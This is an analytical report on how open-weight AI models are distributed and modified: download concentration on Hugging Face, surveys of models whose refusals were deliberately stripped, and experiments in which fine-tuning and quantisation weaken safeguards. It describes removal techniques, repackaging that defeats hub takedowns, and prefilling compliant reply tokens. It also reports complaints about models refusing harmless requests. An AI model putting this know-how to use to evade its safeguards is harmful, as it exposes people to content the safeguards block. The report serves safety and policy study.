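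Downloads are also far less concentrated among uploaders than they were. Longpre and colleagues report that the HHI in 2021 began at about 3,000 for countries and 6,000 for developers, once converted to the same scale. These two values are probably swapped, because an HHI of 6,000 requires one developer to have at least 60% of downloads, and their estimate for Google, Meta and OpenAI combined is 40–60%. Even 3,000 would be more than five times the recent figure, though the two figures may not credit copies in the same way. Longpre and colleagues advise using their data for trends and relative popularity, not for exact measures of concentration.

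They also use the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality across all uploaders, including the smallest:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of uploaders, xᵢ is the number of downloads for uploader i, and x̄ is the average per uploader. The result is 0 if all uploaders have the same number of downloads and approaches 1 if one uploader has them all. If four uploaders have 10, 10, 10 and 70 downloads, the Gini coefficient is 0.45 and the HHI is 5,200. If another 96 people upload models that nobody downloads, the HHI stays at 5,200 but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.98.

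By August 2026, 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, and about 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to theCUBE Research. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman calculated a Gini coefficient of about 0.78 for just the 3,000 most popular models in July 2026. Including the millions of less popular models would raise it.

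Because downloads are so concentrated, a hub could cover nearly all of them by checking only the most downloaded 1.5% of models, or about 44,000 of the 2.96 million then on the site. That would be a lot of work, but it is conceivable. This approach would miss harmful models with few users, such as an add-on for making sexual images of one private person, and the hub could check a model only after it had become popular.

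In Longpre and colleagues' study, the 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week account for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face (2026) seems to have mistakenly attributed this percentage to the 200 most-downloaded models overall, whose real share is presumably lower.

### The same traffic grouped by original developer

Downloads of language models look much more concentrated when those of each copy are credited to the company that trained the original. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models from November 2023 to March 2026. They used historical data from Hugging Face for six large developers and, from July 2025, collected the site's public download counts every day. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Chinese models had overtaken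 American ones in summer 2025.

Qwen accounted for most of the Chinese total. Its models had 942 million downloads, compared with 476 million for Llama. In February 2026 Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, more than twice as many as the next eight large developers combined. Small models drove this lead. Six Qwen models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had about as many downloads that month as all the models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia and three Chinese rivals combined.

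Qwen has also become the usual starting point for other people's models. Its share of new fine-tunes and adaptations rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Lambert and Brand excluded files converted for home computers from this count because so many people upload them for small, popular models. The exclusion makes sense for measuring whose work developers build on, but it also leaves out most of the repackagers.

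Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 51% of language-model downloads by September 2026, up from 29% a year earlier, according to The Stochastic Parrot, whose count includes copies. A 51% share alone adds 2,601 points to the HHI, so this market is highly concentrated whatever the other shares are. Half of all language-model downloads on Hugging Face are now of models that began with Alibaba's decisions about training data and refusals, although fine-tuners may have changed the results since.

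Published figures for China's share of downloads also differ widely because of these counting choices. Longpre and colleagues report 17.1%, but they count all kinds of models and credit downloads to the uploader, so more than half are credited to unaffiliated users and online groups with no country. Hugging Face gives 41%, which the Turkish news report *Çin'in açık kaynaklı yapay zekâ stratejisi meyve verdi*, from DonanımHaber, describes as the share of language-model downloads from February 2025 to February 2026. Lambert and Brand's totals work out to 56%, but include only models from known developers in three regions.

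### The hub behind every download

Counting accounts treats lmstudio-community and DeepSeek as independent uploaders. Neither can tell the other what precision to use, but Hugging Face could remove both accounts at once.

| Downloads grouped by | Models covered | HHI | Power that the shares describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploader | All kinds, under a year old, to August 2025 | 463–566 | Precision, chat template, model card |
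| Original developer | Language models, September 2026 | At least 2,600 | Training data, trained refusals |
| Hub | Either of the above | 10,000 | Removal, search ranking, the tools for gating |

The last row shows 10,000 only because both counts cover a single hub, Hugging Face. It doesn't mean that Hugging Face has a monopoly on distributing open-weight models. Measuring its share would require adding up downloads from every hub, which neither Longpre and colleagues nor Lambert and Brand did. But a hub with 43% of all downloads adds 1,849 points, enough to make the market highly concentrated however the others divide the rest. Both teams call Hugging Face the main place people go for open models, so its share is probably at least that high.

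Hugging Face has also kept growing, and its larger catalogue gives people another reason to look there first. It had 13 million users in 2025 and more than 3 million public models by late November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's autumn report.

Besides being able to delete uploads, Hugging Face decides how much an organisation can store and how fast other people can download it. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models together with their training data, announced in August that Hugging Face was roughly tripling its storage to nearly two petabytes and lifting the standard limits on its download traffic. Ai2 expects even its largest datasets to download at full speed as a result. This arrangement was friendly, but a hub could use the same settings to slow the spread of a model that it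 did not want to ban.

### Traffic that the records miss

Lambert and Brand list ModelScope, Alibaba's hub in China, among the channels missing from their figures. Chinese developers lead the ranking even without it, so Qwen's true lead may be larger. The figures also exclude downloads from Ollama's registry. This makes Hugging Face's share of the models people run at home uncertain, and repackagers matter most for home use.

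Companies that host models create a much larger gap in download records, because a provider can download a model once and use it to answer millions of requests. Some evidence on this traffic comes from the aggregator OpenRouter, which gave Lambert and Brand monthly figures for the ten open models that processed the most tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

The two measures can differ greatly. DeepSeek's models handled up to 75.6% of those tokens in June 2025, when Mistral still had more downloads. Xiaomi released a large model in December 2025 and had 27.2% of the tokens by January, without a comparable rise in downloads. Meta's recorded share fell from 37.4% to zero in seven months while it remained second in total downloads, though zero here means only that none of its models made the monthly top ten.

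Lambert and Brand conclude that all available measures of use correlate strongly with downloads. This is roughly true when comparing China and the United States, with Chinese models accounting for 72.7% of the tokens by January 2026, but not when comparing individual companies. Small models make up most downloads, while the heaviest use on OpenRouter is of a few very large models that hardly anyone can run at home.

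Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter's data but rejected them because they thought its users and choice of models were too limited, and its figures skewed towards models that people can't easily rent elsewhere. Aggregators like OpenRouter have since become more relevant. The share of OpenRouter's tokens that went to open-weight models rose from about a third in late 2025 to more than half by mid-2026, according to a Mozilla report summarised in @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* reports that at Vercel, which also passes requests on to many models, open models' share was almost a third in June 2026.

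These token figures show which model answered but not which provider ran it, so they can't show whose safety filters applied. Half of OpenRouter's traffic for a given model might be spread over ten providers, or it might all go to one, whose filter would then cover a great many users.

### What one download means

Hugging Face's public counter records requests for certain files, such as a model's configuration file, including automated and repeat requests. Friedman counted 2.81 billion of these requests in 30 days for just 3,000 models. Longpre and colleagues, counting at most one per user per day, found 2.2 billion in five years for 851,000 models. Use of the site has grown since, but that can't explain most of the difference. Because of automated and repeat requests, the 3 billion downloads in six months that Global Times reports for Qwen represent far fewer than 3 billion users.

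Much of the raw count also comes from models that have little to do with the safeguards in dispute. The most popular model in Friedman's sample, with 9.1% of downloads, compares sentences for similarity and can't answer or refuse a question. Text-generating models accounted for only 17.6% of downloads. A claim about Hugging Face's share of "AI downloads" may therefore mostly describe downloads of search tools.

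A download may not lead to a deployed product. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, only 51% of development teams using open models had deployed one, according to @IT.

The full history includes only models that were still public when Longpre and colleagues collected the data. It omits anything that Hugging Face or the uploader had already deleted, including every model the company had removed for breaking its rules and not restored. This is the most awkward gap for anyone studying moderation, because judging whether removal works requires data on how popular those models were and whether people moved to similar ones afterwards.

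Hugging Face could presumably supply them, but most of the evidence on the company's position already depends on the company itself, which is a problem. Four of the nine researchers on Longpre and colleagues' study work there, including Kaffee, who co-led the study and was in charge of collecting the download data. Lambert and Brand are independent of Hugging Face but relied on it for their earlier figures, and the company produces the seasonal reports itself.

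There is no sign that anyone skewed the results, and much of the material is inconvenient for Hugging Face, which stresses how open and diverse its site is. But the study measures concentration only among models, developers and countries, not among hubs. Outsiders can rerun the analysis on the dataset the team published, but they can't check how the team removed duplicate downloads, because that would require user-level logs, which Hugging Face has good privacy reasons not to release.

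## Surveys of models whose safeguards have been removed

Hugging Face's download records show whose copy of a model people downloaded, but not whether that copy still refuses harmful requests. Several teams have tried to count models whose trained refusals someone has deliberately removed. Their totals range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000, mostly because the teams counted different things. Their findings on who distributes these models are more consistent, and matter more for deciding what a hub could do about them.

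### How 10a Labs counted

The most detailed count of models stripped of their safeguards is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which the AI security company 10a Labs published in September 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, that uploaders use to advertise stripped models. They also went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the resulting 17,727 candidates and rejected 30% as false hits. The remaining 12,360 date from January 2024 to early March 2026, and GPT-5 divided them into 3,471 stripped originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges (blends of a stripped model with others) and 178 malicious datasets.

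Nobody compared GPT-5's decisions with a human's, so the error rate is unknown. The search also depends on what uploaders write about their models. It probably misses models with their safeguards removed if the uploader presents them as ordinary fine-tunes, and it counts models whose uploaders tried to remove the refusals and failed.

The labels do seem to reflect a difference in behavior, though. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Smaller modified models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones. One unmodified model complied with 39%, so a model's original safeguards aren't necessarily strong.

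### Why 10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point

At least 1,055 accounts removed safeguards from models and published the results, and 61% of them published only one such model. Repackaging these models is far more concentrated. At least 1,011 accounts did it, but three made 52% of the 8,164 repackaged copies, and the largest made 36% by itself. Its operators run a partly automated system and take public requests, with about 3,000 discussions so far. Only 24% of the accounts that removed safeguards also repackage models.

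If Hugging Face deletes the original upload of a stripped model, compressed copies stay online under other accounts, and these run most easily on ordinary computers. Acting against producers is also slow because there are so many of them. A few repackagers handle half the copies, so a hub could most easily reduce the supply by acting against them. This is why 10a Labs calls redistribution the ecosystem's "narrowest point".

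The production of stripped copies may be even more concentrated than it appears. The owner of the third-largest account describes himself as part of the largest account's team, and together those two accounts made 40% of the copies. But the third-largest account holds 364 stripped copies among more than 26,000 models, because its owner converts almost anything. That is about 1.4% of its models, although 10a Labs gives the share as 6%. Closing the account would remove more than 25,000 other models, so a hub would do better to act on individual copies.

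Other people could also take over the repackaging. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey of models stripped of safeguards, lists a compression service on Hugging Face itself among the tools that people use to make such copies. A new repackager would need time to build the same automation and following, but wouldn't need any rare skill.

Counting copies doesn't show how many people use them. According to Sokhansanj, quantised (compressed) versions make up 47.5% of the pages for stripped models but only 10.1% of their downloads, which would make repackagers much less important than 10a Labs thinks. The download share is hard to reconcile with Sokhansanj's finding that the busiest account had 21.5% of all the downloads, because 10a Labs identifies that account as the largest repackager of compressed models. Sokhansanj treated any page without an explicit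 precision label as uncompressed, which probably misclassified many compressed copies.

Downloads of models with safeguards removed are very concentrated. Models from five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads, and those from 20 accounts received 85.8%. 10a Labs incorrectly cites this result as the top 5% of producers having 60% of the models, confusing five accounts with 5% of producers and downloads with models.

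### Ready-made entries in Ollama's catalogue

10a Labs also searched GitHub for applications that use, recommend or default to stripped models, and found 1,643. Developers published about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140–188 a month by late 2025. Producers published about 89 original stripped models a month until November 2025, when removing safeguards became much easier, and about 338 a month afterwards. Growth in applications had already sped up in mid-2025, so this surge can't explain that earlier growth.

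In their instructions, 43% of the applications mention Ollama, compared with 14% that mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. A total of 499 applications, or 30%, use a single family of models with their safeguards removed. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's place in Ollama's registry.

What 10a Labs calls the registry's "default availability" means that a developer can get a working version of a stripped model from Ollama with one short command, without having to choose among dozens of pages, formats and levels of precision. The developer still has to type the stripped model's name, and Ollama doesn't give a stripped model to someone who asks for Llama.

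In January 2026, at least six entries in Ollama's catalogue were labelled uncensored. Together they had about 5.2 million downloads, while Llama 3.1 alone had 109.3 million. None of the six had been updated for at least a year, so developers who choose them seem to accept an old model for convenience. Another entry, from the family behind those 499 applications, had 3.6 million downloads and a description that didn't mention refusals. Someone could install it without realising that its makers approached safety differently from Meta.

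The timing fits 10a Labs' explanation but doesn't prove it. Ollama may have become more popular with developers in general, and 10a Labs gives no growth rate for applications built on ordinary models. GitHub also shows what people publish, which may differ from what they run. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* gives a partial view of what they run. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 publicly accessible computers running Ollama. The leading model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, and 72% of the quantisation levels recorded were 4-bit.

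At least 201 of those computers, or about 0.1%, used standard "uncensored" prompts that told the model to drop its safeguards. This is a minimum because the scan could not read many of the prompts. The scan also can't measure how common models with safeguards removed from their weights are, since it would presumably count a Llama model modified this way as a Llama.

Ollama could delete its entries for models whose safeguards have been removed, which would probably deter some developers. But anyone could still type a longer command to download such models from Hugging Face through the integration between the two services.

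### Why the totals differ

Lin and colleagues used a different method and found 11,598 stripped models on Hugging Face by July 2025. They started with models and datasets they had already labelled, mapped which models were derived from which others, and trained a classifier to spread the labels along those links. The method can identify a model trained on a dataset known to be toxic, even if the model's own page gives no sign of it. In their tests, a sample of 84 models the classifier had flagged answered 69% of harmful prompts without a refusal, compared with 23% for 22 models it had marked as safe.

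Lin and colleagues define an uncensored model as one without proper safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them. The most downloaded model in their survey is Mistral 7B, an original release with almost 20 million downloads. Seven of the ten most downloaded are original releases from Mistral or EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and those seven account for about 40% of all downloads in the survey. The download total is therefore a poor measure of demand for models whose safeguards have been removed.

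Sokhansanj counted 8,608 pages in September 2025. The search terms included "roleplay", which brings in models made for fiction whose makers may not have changed how the models refuse requests. They also included "unlock" and "freed", which are broad enough to match some unrelated models.

Two news stories give narrower counts. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story from the American broadcaster NPR, reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models made with one removal technique, up from about 600 in 2024. In the Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times investigation, the developer of one removal program said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads.

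| Source | Data up to | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without proper safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598, of which 8,647 are compressed copies |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Pages matching keywords, including "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Pages that GPT-5 judged relevant, from 2024 onwards | 12,360, of which 3,471 are stripped originals |
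| NPR | May 2026 | Models made with one technique | Over 6,000 |
| Financial Times | May 2026 | Models made with one program, by its developer's own count | Over 3,500 |

Much of the difference between the counts comes from copies. Without compressed copies, Lin and colleagues' total falls to 2,951, fairly close to the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs counted. The program developer's figure of 3,500 probably includes copies too. By 10a Labs' figures, people were making roughly 180 originals a month with his program, which would have added up to little more than 1,000 by May 2026.

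A few thousand distinct stripped models is therefore a reasonable estimate for early 2026. The tenfold rise since 2024 that NPR reported shows how quickly one technique spread, but some of the increase may have come from people switching to it from other techniques. Stripped models are also a small part of Hugging Face. The 8,608 model pages in Sokhansanj's survey were about 0.4% of the models on the site at the time, and their 43.1 million recorded downloads were only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary Qwen model.

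None of the three research surveys covers image models, which account for some of the worst documented harm. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A small number of language models with their safeguards removed is therefore not evidence that modified models of all kinds do little harm.

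### Who applies the "Not-For-All-Audiences" tag

Lin and colleagues found that 1,916 of the models they surveyed, or 16.5%, carried the tag "Not-For-All-Audiences". They took the tag to mean that Hugging Face had identified a model as breaking its content policy. If so, the company would have missed more than four-fifths of the models in the survey.

Hugging Face's *Model Cards* tells uploaders to add the tag themselves, in the settings at the top of the model card. The tag only triggers the site's pop-up warning. Elsewhere, Hugging Face describes it as guidance that helps people avoid violent and sexual content they didn't ask for. A model with the tag can still comply fully with the rules.

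Hugging Face employees sometimes propose adding the not-for-all-audiences (NFAA) tag themselves. In *Add NFAA tag*, an employee did so through a public request on the model's page. Other users also make such requests, as in *Add not-for-all-audiances tag to comply with HF guidelines*. Nobody has published how many tags originated with uploaders, other users or employees.

The 16.5% is therefore the share of these models that carry a warning, and most of these warnings are an unknown mix of voluntary and requested ones. It isn't a moderation rate, which would also have to include the models that Hugging Face had already deleted, and a survey of surviving pages can't count those. Not every stripped model would need this warning either, since a model made for programming may have nothing to do with sex or violence.

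### How copies affect the chance of removal

Repackaging makes stripped models hard to remove because a hub must remove every copy. Suppose three copies of a model are online and a hub removes each one with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The hub removes all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so at least one survives about 49% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how often hubs find such copies.

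If a hub removes each of n copies of a model independently with probability p, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − pⁿ. When p is 80%, that chance is 49% with three copies and 89% with ten. To bring it below 5% with three copies, the hub would need to remove each one with a probability above 98%.

10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, so a model could plausibly exist in three or four versions, counting the original. But one producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged about 1.9. Some originals presumably have no copies, and deleting those from the hub would make them publicly unavailable unless someone had uploaded them to another site.

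The independence assumption is the most likely to fail, because copies often share an account and a hub can remove a whole account at once. Finding one copy could also prompt the hub to look for the others.

| How the hub removes the three copies | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|
| Each separately | 1 − 0.8³ = 49% |
| Two share an account, which it removes as a whole | 1 − 0.8² = 36% |
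| All three share an account, which it removes as a whole | 1 − 0.8 = 20% |
| They are on separate accounts, but finding any one leads it to all three | 0.2³ = 0.8% |

The average number of surviving copies is 0.6 in each of the first three cases. Sharing an account only makes the copies survive or disappear together. Coordinated removal works much better because the hub fails only if it misses every copy.

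A hub has to recognise copies of a model to coordinate their removal. Comparing files doesn't identify compressed copies, because compression changes the files. Hugging Face lets uploaders state which model theirs came from, and visitors can search for everything derived from a given model. This works well when uploaders fill in the field, but 10a Labs couldn't trace 6.3% of the pages to an original model family, mostly because repackagers had left this information out. Uploaders would have more reason to omit it if hubs used it to delete their work.

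The second-largest repackager in 10a Labs' survey had 936 copies, 11% of the total, but its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed them. It says the 936 models persist as copies elsewhere, but doesn't say how many had a surviving equivalent. Checking that number would test the persistence argument far better than any calculation.

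The number of copies also changes over time. 404 Media found that the people who archived deleted Civitai models had built a separate site where visitors could look up a model's new location on Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found copies of 3,826 of the models they studied, or 33%, on at least one of five other sites, mainly the Chinese hubs OpenCSG and ModelScope. After they reported their findings, OpenCSG and another Chinese hub, WiseModel, promised to improve their services.

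### What people use stripped models for

10a Labs classified 411 of its 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues judged only 14 of 229 GitHub applications malicious, about 6%. Two security professionals classified the applications for Lin and colleagues, while 10a Labs reports no human check of its classifications. The two surveys also define "malicious" differently. Of Lin and colleagues' 14 malicious applications, 11 were for "not safe for work" role-play, including a chatbot that imitates Hitler, and three were for "not safe for work" stories. 10a Labs' category covers hacking, fraud, malware and content that exploits the lack of safeguards, but its data include only nine dedicated malware generators.

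General chatbots are the largest group in 10a Labs' survey, at 37%. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs make up 16% each. A security tool might help a company test its own network or help a criminal break into someone else's, and its description often doesn't make clear which it is for. 10a Labs calls the other 75% of applications ambiguous for this reason.

Some uses of these models are serious abuses. Lin and colleagues describe a role-play service with over 14,000 active users. The service ran on models whose safeguards had been removed, and it had reportedly offered prompts involving child sexual abuse. NPR cites a message in which a user of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack. These cases show that people with bad intentions want such models, but they don't show how much the models helped.

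Some security professionals also want models without safeguards. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they are useful for catching criminals and for cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, said that police could use them to simulate possible attacks. A model that refuses to discuss an attack is little help to someone preparing a defence against it. GitHub made a similar argument to the Financial Times about code that could be used to develop malware, which it allows because the code has educational value.

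Ordinary users also complain about models that refuse harmless requests, and what counts as harmful depends on who decides. Sokhansanj's 50 "unsafe" prompts include a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, because Chinese rules restrict such content. A person in another country who removes that refusal removes political censorship, but may also remove the refusal to write a phishing message, since people who remove a model's safeguards rarely limit themselves to one subject.

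The developer of the removal program makes the broadest defence. He told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what AI may say, which he thinks creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, their advantage will become permanent. He is also working to keep his program available in case hubs begin deleting the models people make with it. His argument is a good reason not to let a few companies set every limit, but it does not follow that a hub must host every unrestricted model.

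Inference providers have mostly chosen not to offer models whose safeguards have been removed. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one such model among the 529 available through OpenRouter. Exceptions include a commercial service that commissioned a stripped version of a Mistral model, which repackagers then turned into 73 copies. Sokhansanj suggests letting communities or individuals adjust a model's values to their own, so that someone annoyed by a few unnecessary refusals would have less reason to download a model that refuses almost nothing.

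## Experiments on what happens to safeguards when a model is fine-tuned, quantised or hosted by someone else

Uploaders who remove refusals on purpose usually advertise it. Most people who modify open-weight models have other aims, such as making a better mathematics tutor, a file that fits on a laptop or a cheaper service. Their changes can also weaken refusals, and the usual quality checks may not reveal this. The size of the effect varies greatly, and compression sometimes makes a model refuse more.

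### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of harmless instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average, according to a summary by Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same for Llama 2 and Mistral models trained on the narrower tasks of school mathematics, sentiment classification and computer code.

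Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with models that complied with almost no harmful requests. After training on 100 harmless examples, some complied with as many as 85.7%. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so a developer checking whether the model still worked might have noticed little.

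Guo and colleagues compared the training examples that push a model's weights most strongly in a direction that conflicts with safety, those that do so least, and a random selection. All three did similar damage to safeguards. This counts against the explanation of other researchers, who had blamed the damage on a minority of unusual examples that conflict with safety in this way. If they were right, a careful fine-tuner could screen those examples out.

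Guo and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on a kind of switch near the end of the model's computation. A model learns about harmful subjects in its original training, and refusal training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests. When they read the model's intermediate layers after fine-tuning, the signal favouring refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal favouring compliance grew earlier and ended up stronger. This would explain why the damage is easy to reverse. A few safety examples restored refusals, and starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut harmful answers by 50% without changing any weights.

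The 85.7% is a worst case. The model that Guo and colleagues analysed most closely learned its refusals from the Align-10k training set, and a large developer's safety training is presumably more extensive. Fine-tuning a small add-on (a LoRA) instead of the whole model also reduced the early damage, but this protection weakened as the training data grew.

Fraser and colleagues used LoRAs to train 150 versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. Training on about 14,600 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly made both models fulfil a substantially larger share of the requests. After four rounds of training on Dolly, a Llama model might fulfil 73% or 82% of them, depending on the random seed. Anyone who compares two fine-tuned models after a single run of each could therefore mistake chance for a real difference.

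This experiment may be flawed. Fraser and colleagues describe their starting models as instruction-tuned, but their footnotes link to the versions that Meta and Mistral published before instruction training. If they used those versions, the models had few trained refusals to lose, and the increase in harmfulness may come partly from the models learning to answer questions at all. Harmfulness rose much less when Llama trained on its own answers to the same questions, which fits this reading. Fraser and colleagues instead conclude that new content in the training data causes most of the damage.

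### What public fine-tunes lose

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with eight related models that other people had published on Hugging Face. On a safety score based on five sets of harmful prompts, the eight scored 4.9 points lower on average, a much smaller drop than the collapse that Guo and colleagues produced.

Individual models varied widely around the average. Two lost 17.5 and 14.2 points, five lost between 1 and 6, and one gained 6.2. The model with the largest loss is Meta's own release from before instruction training, not a fine-tune of the instruct model. Without that release, the average loss is about 3.1 points. The score may also be insensitive, because an abliterated model, whose maker had tried to remove its refusals, lost only 1.9 points.

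Four relatives of a small Qwen model showed no average loss of safety. Their main problem was refusing more harmless requests. Han and Takahashi chose mostly well-documented models, whose makers may be more careful than most, and included some that were deliberately made unsafe. The sample suggests that many public fine-tunes lose little safety and a few lose a lot, but it is too small and selective to give a rate for the whole site.

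### How Nous Research changed Qwen's values

Fine-tuners can also change a model's values deliberately, for reasons many readers would approve of. In November 2026 Nous Research, a laboratory in Texas, released Arete-27B, a retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Nous wanted the model to speak openly about subjects that China censors, such as the 1989 killing of protesters in Beijing, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors*. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values".

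The retraining used about 52.8 million tokens of text, which Nous called insignificant next to Qwen's original training. A Russian news report, *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда*, adds that Nous made two passes over this text and used Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, as the teacher. Nous first planned to use Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra but found that it had also absorbed Chinese positions.

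Nous tested Arete on 803 prompts. The share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%, about the same as for the Western models Nous tested, and the factual accuracy score rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5. Cybernews also reports that Arete kept its ability to carry out tasks, but gives no figure for how often it still refuses dangerous requests. Someone should check this, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

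The prompts covered free speech, ideology, free markets, education, data protection, democracy and the environment. Preferring a particular answer about free markets is a political choice, whereas an accurate account of 1989 is easy to defend as fact. Nous described its purpose as reinforcing "Western values", and it chose the training material and the test.

Alibaba's lead in downloads therefore doesn't give it lasting control, since a much smaller company could reverse some of its training decisions without its consent. Nous concluded that the values in any open model are "only ever one fine-tune away", and this applies to Arete too, since anyone can retrain it.

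### How rounding can change a refusal

Quantising adds no training data, but it can still affect refusals because it rounds the model's weights. With four bits, a weight can take only sixteen values, for example those from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. Weights of 0.23, −0.48 and 0.06 would then become 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1. Suppose the model multiplies these weights by three numbers derived from the prompt, adds the results, and refuses if the total is above zero. Rounding the weights can move the total across zero and so change whether the model refuses. A real model has no such simple rule, but its rounding errors add up or cancel in the same way.

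| Request | Numbers from the prompt | Total before rounding | Total after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 4, −4, 1 | 0.92 + 1.92 + 0.06 = 2.90 | 0.8 + 2.0 + 0.1 = 2.90 |
| Borderline | 3, 1, −2 | 0.69 − 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.09 | 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.10 |

The rounding errors cancel for the clearly harmful request, but they add up for the borderline one and turn a refusal into an answer. If each error had the opposite sign, rounding would make the model more likely to refuse the borderline request.

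Average quality can stay the same because it is measured across many words and prompts, and most of the model's token choices are not close enough for rounding to change them. But refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply, and if rounding changes one of those, the rest of the answer may change too.

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three models of 3–4 billion parameters with their 4-bit quantised copies. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B complied with more harmful requests than the original, but only when Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply. With eight tokens supplied,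 the copy continued into harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. Human labels gave a larger but very uncertain increase of between 6 and 33 percentage points. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change.

To test whether any change of this size to the weights would have the same effect, Kaya built models with weights W + aE, where W is the original weights and E is the rounding error. Setting a to 1 gives the quantised model, and setting it to −1 reverses every error. Compliance changed almost in proportion to a, and reversing the errors appeared to reverse the effect. Random errors of the same size had an average effect close to zero, so the pattern of the rounding errors mattered more than their size.

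At half the real error, Llama's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points, while its ability to predict ordinary text had barely changed. Someone who quantised the model and checked only text prediction, as many do, would probably have missed the drop. None of the 8-bit copies showed a statistically significant change after Kaya corrected for the number of tests.

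### Why the number of bits is a poor guide

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had five linguists rate answers to 1,067 difficult prompts. The linguists judged safe 90.6% of the answers from the original Llama 3.1 8B, 90.8% from a 4-bit copy and 78.8% from a 2-bit copy. Some of the decline at 2 bits came from gibberish and repeated text, which the linguists counted as errors.

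An AI judge, which agreed with the linguists 92% of the time, then compared more methods. QUIK, the method used for that 4-bit Llama, was the safest of three 4-bit methods for Llama but the least safe for Mistral 7B, where it reduced the share of safe answers from 84.8% to 76.4%. A repackager therefore can't assume that a method that tests well on one model will work as well on another.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest losses. It compares 45 quantised versions of six models with less compressed baselines. In ten versions, quality held up while refusals fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods of 4-bit compression. The other formats in the table are for llama.cpp and the local programs built on it.

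| Format | Bits | Versions tested | Quality held but refusals fell | Largest change in refusals, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 2 | 16.4 |
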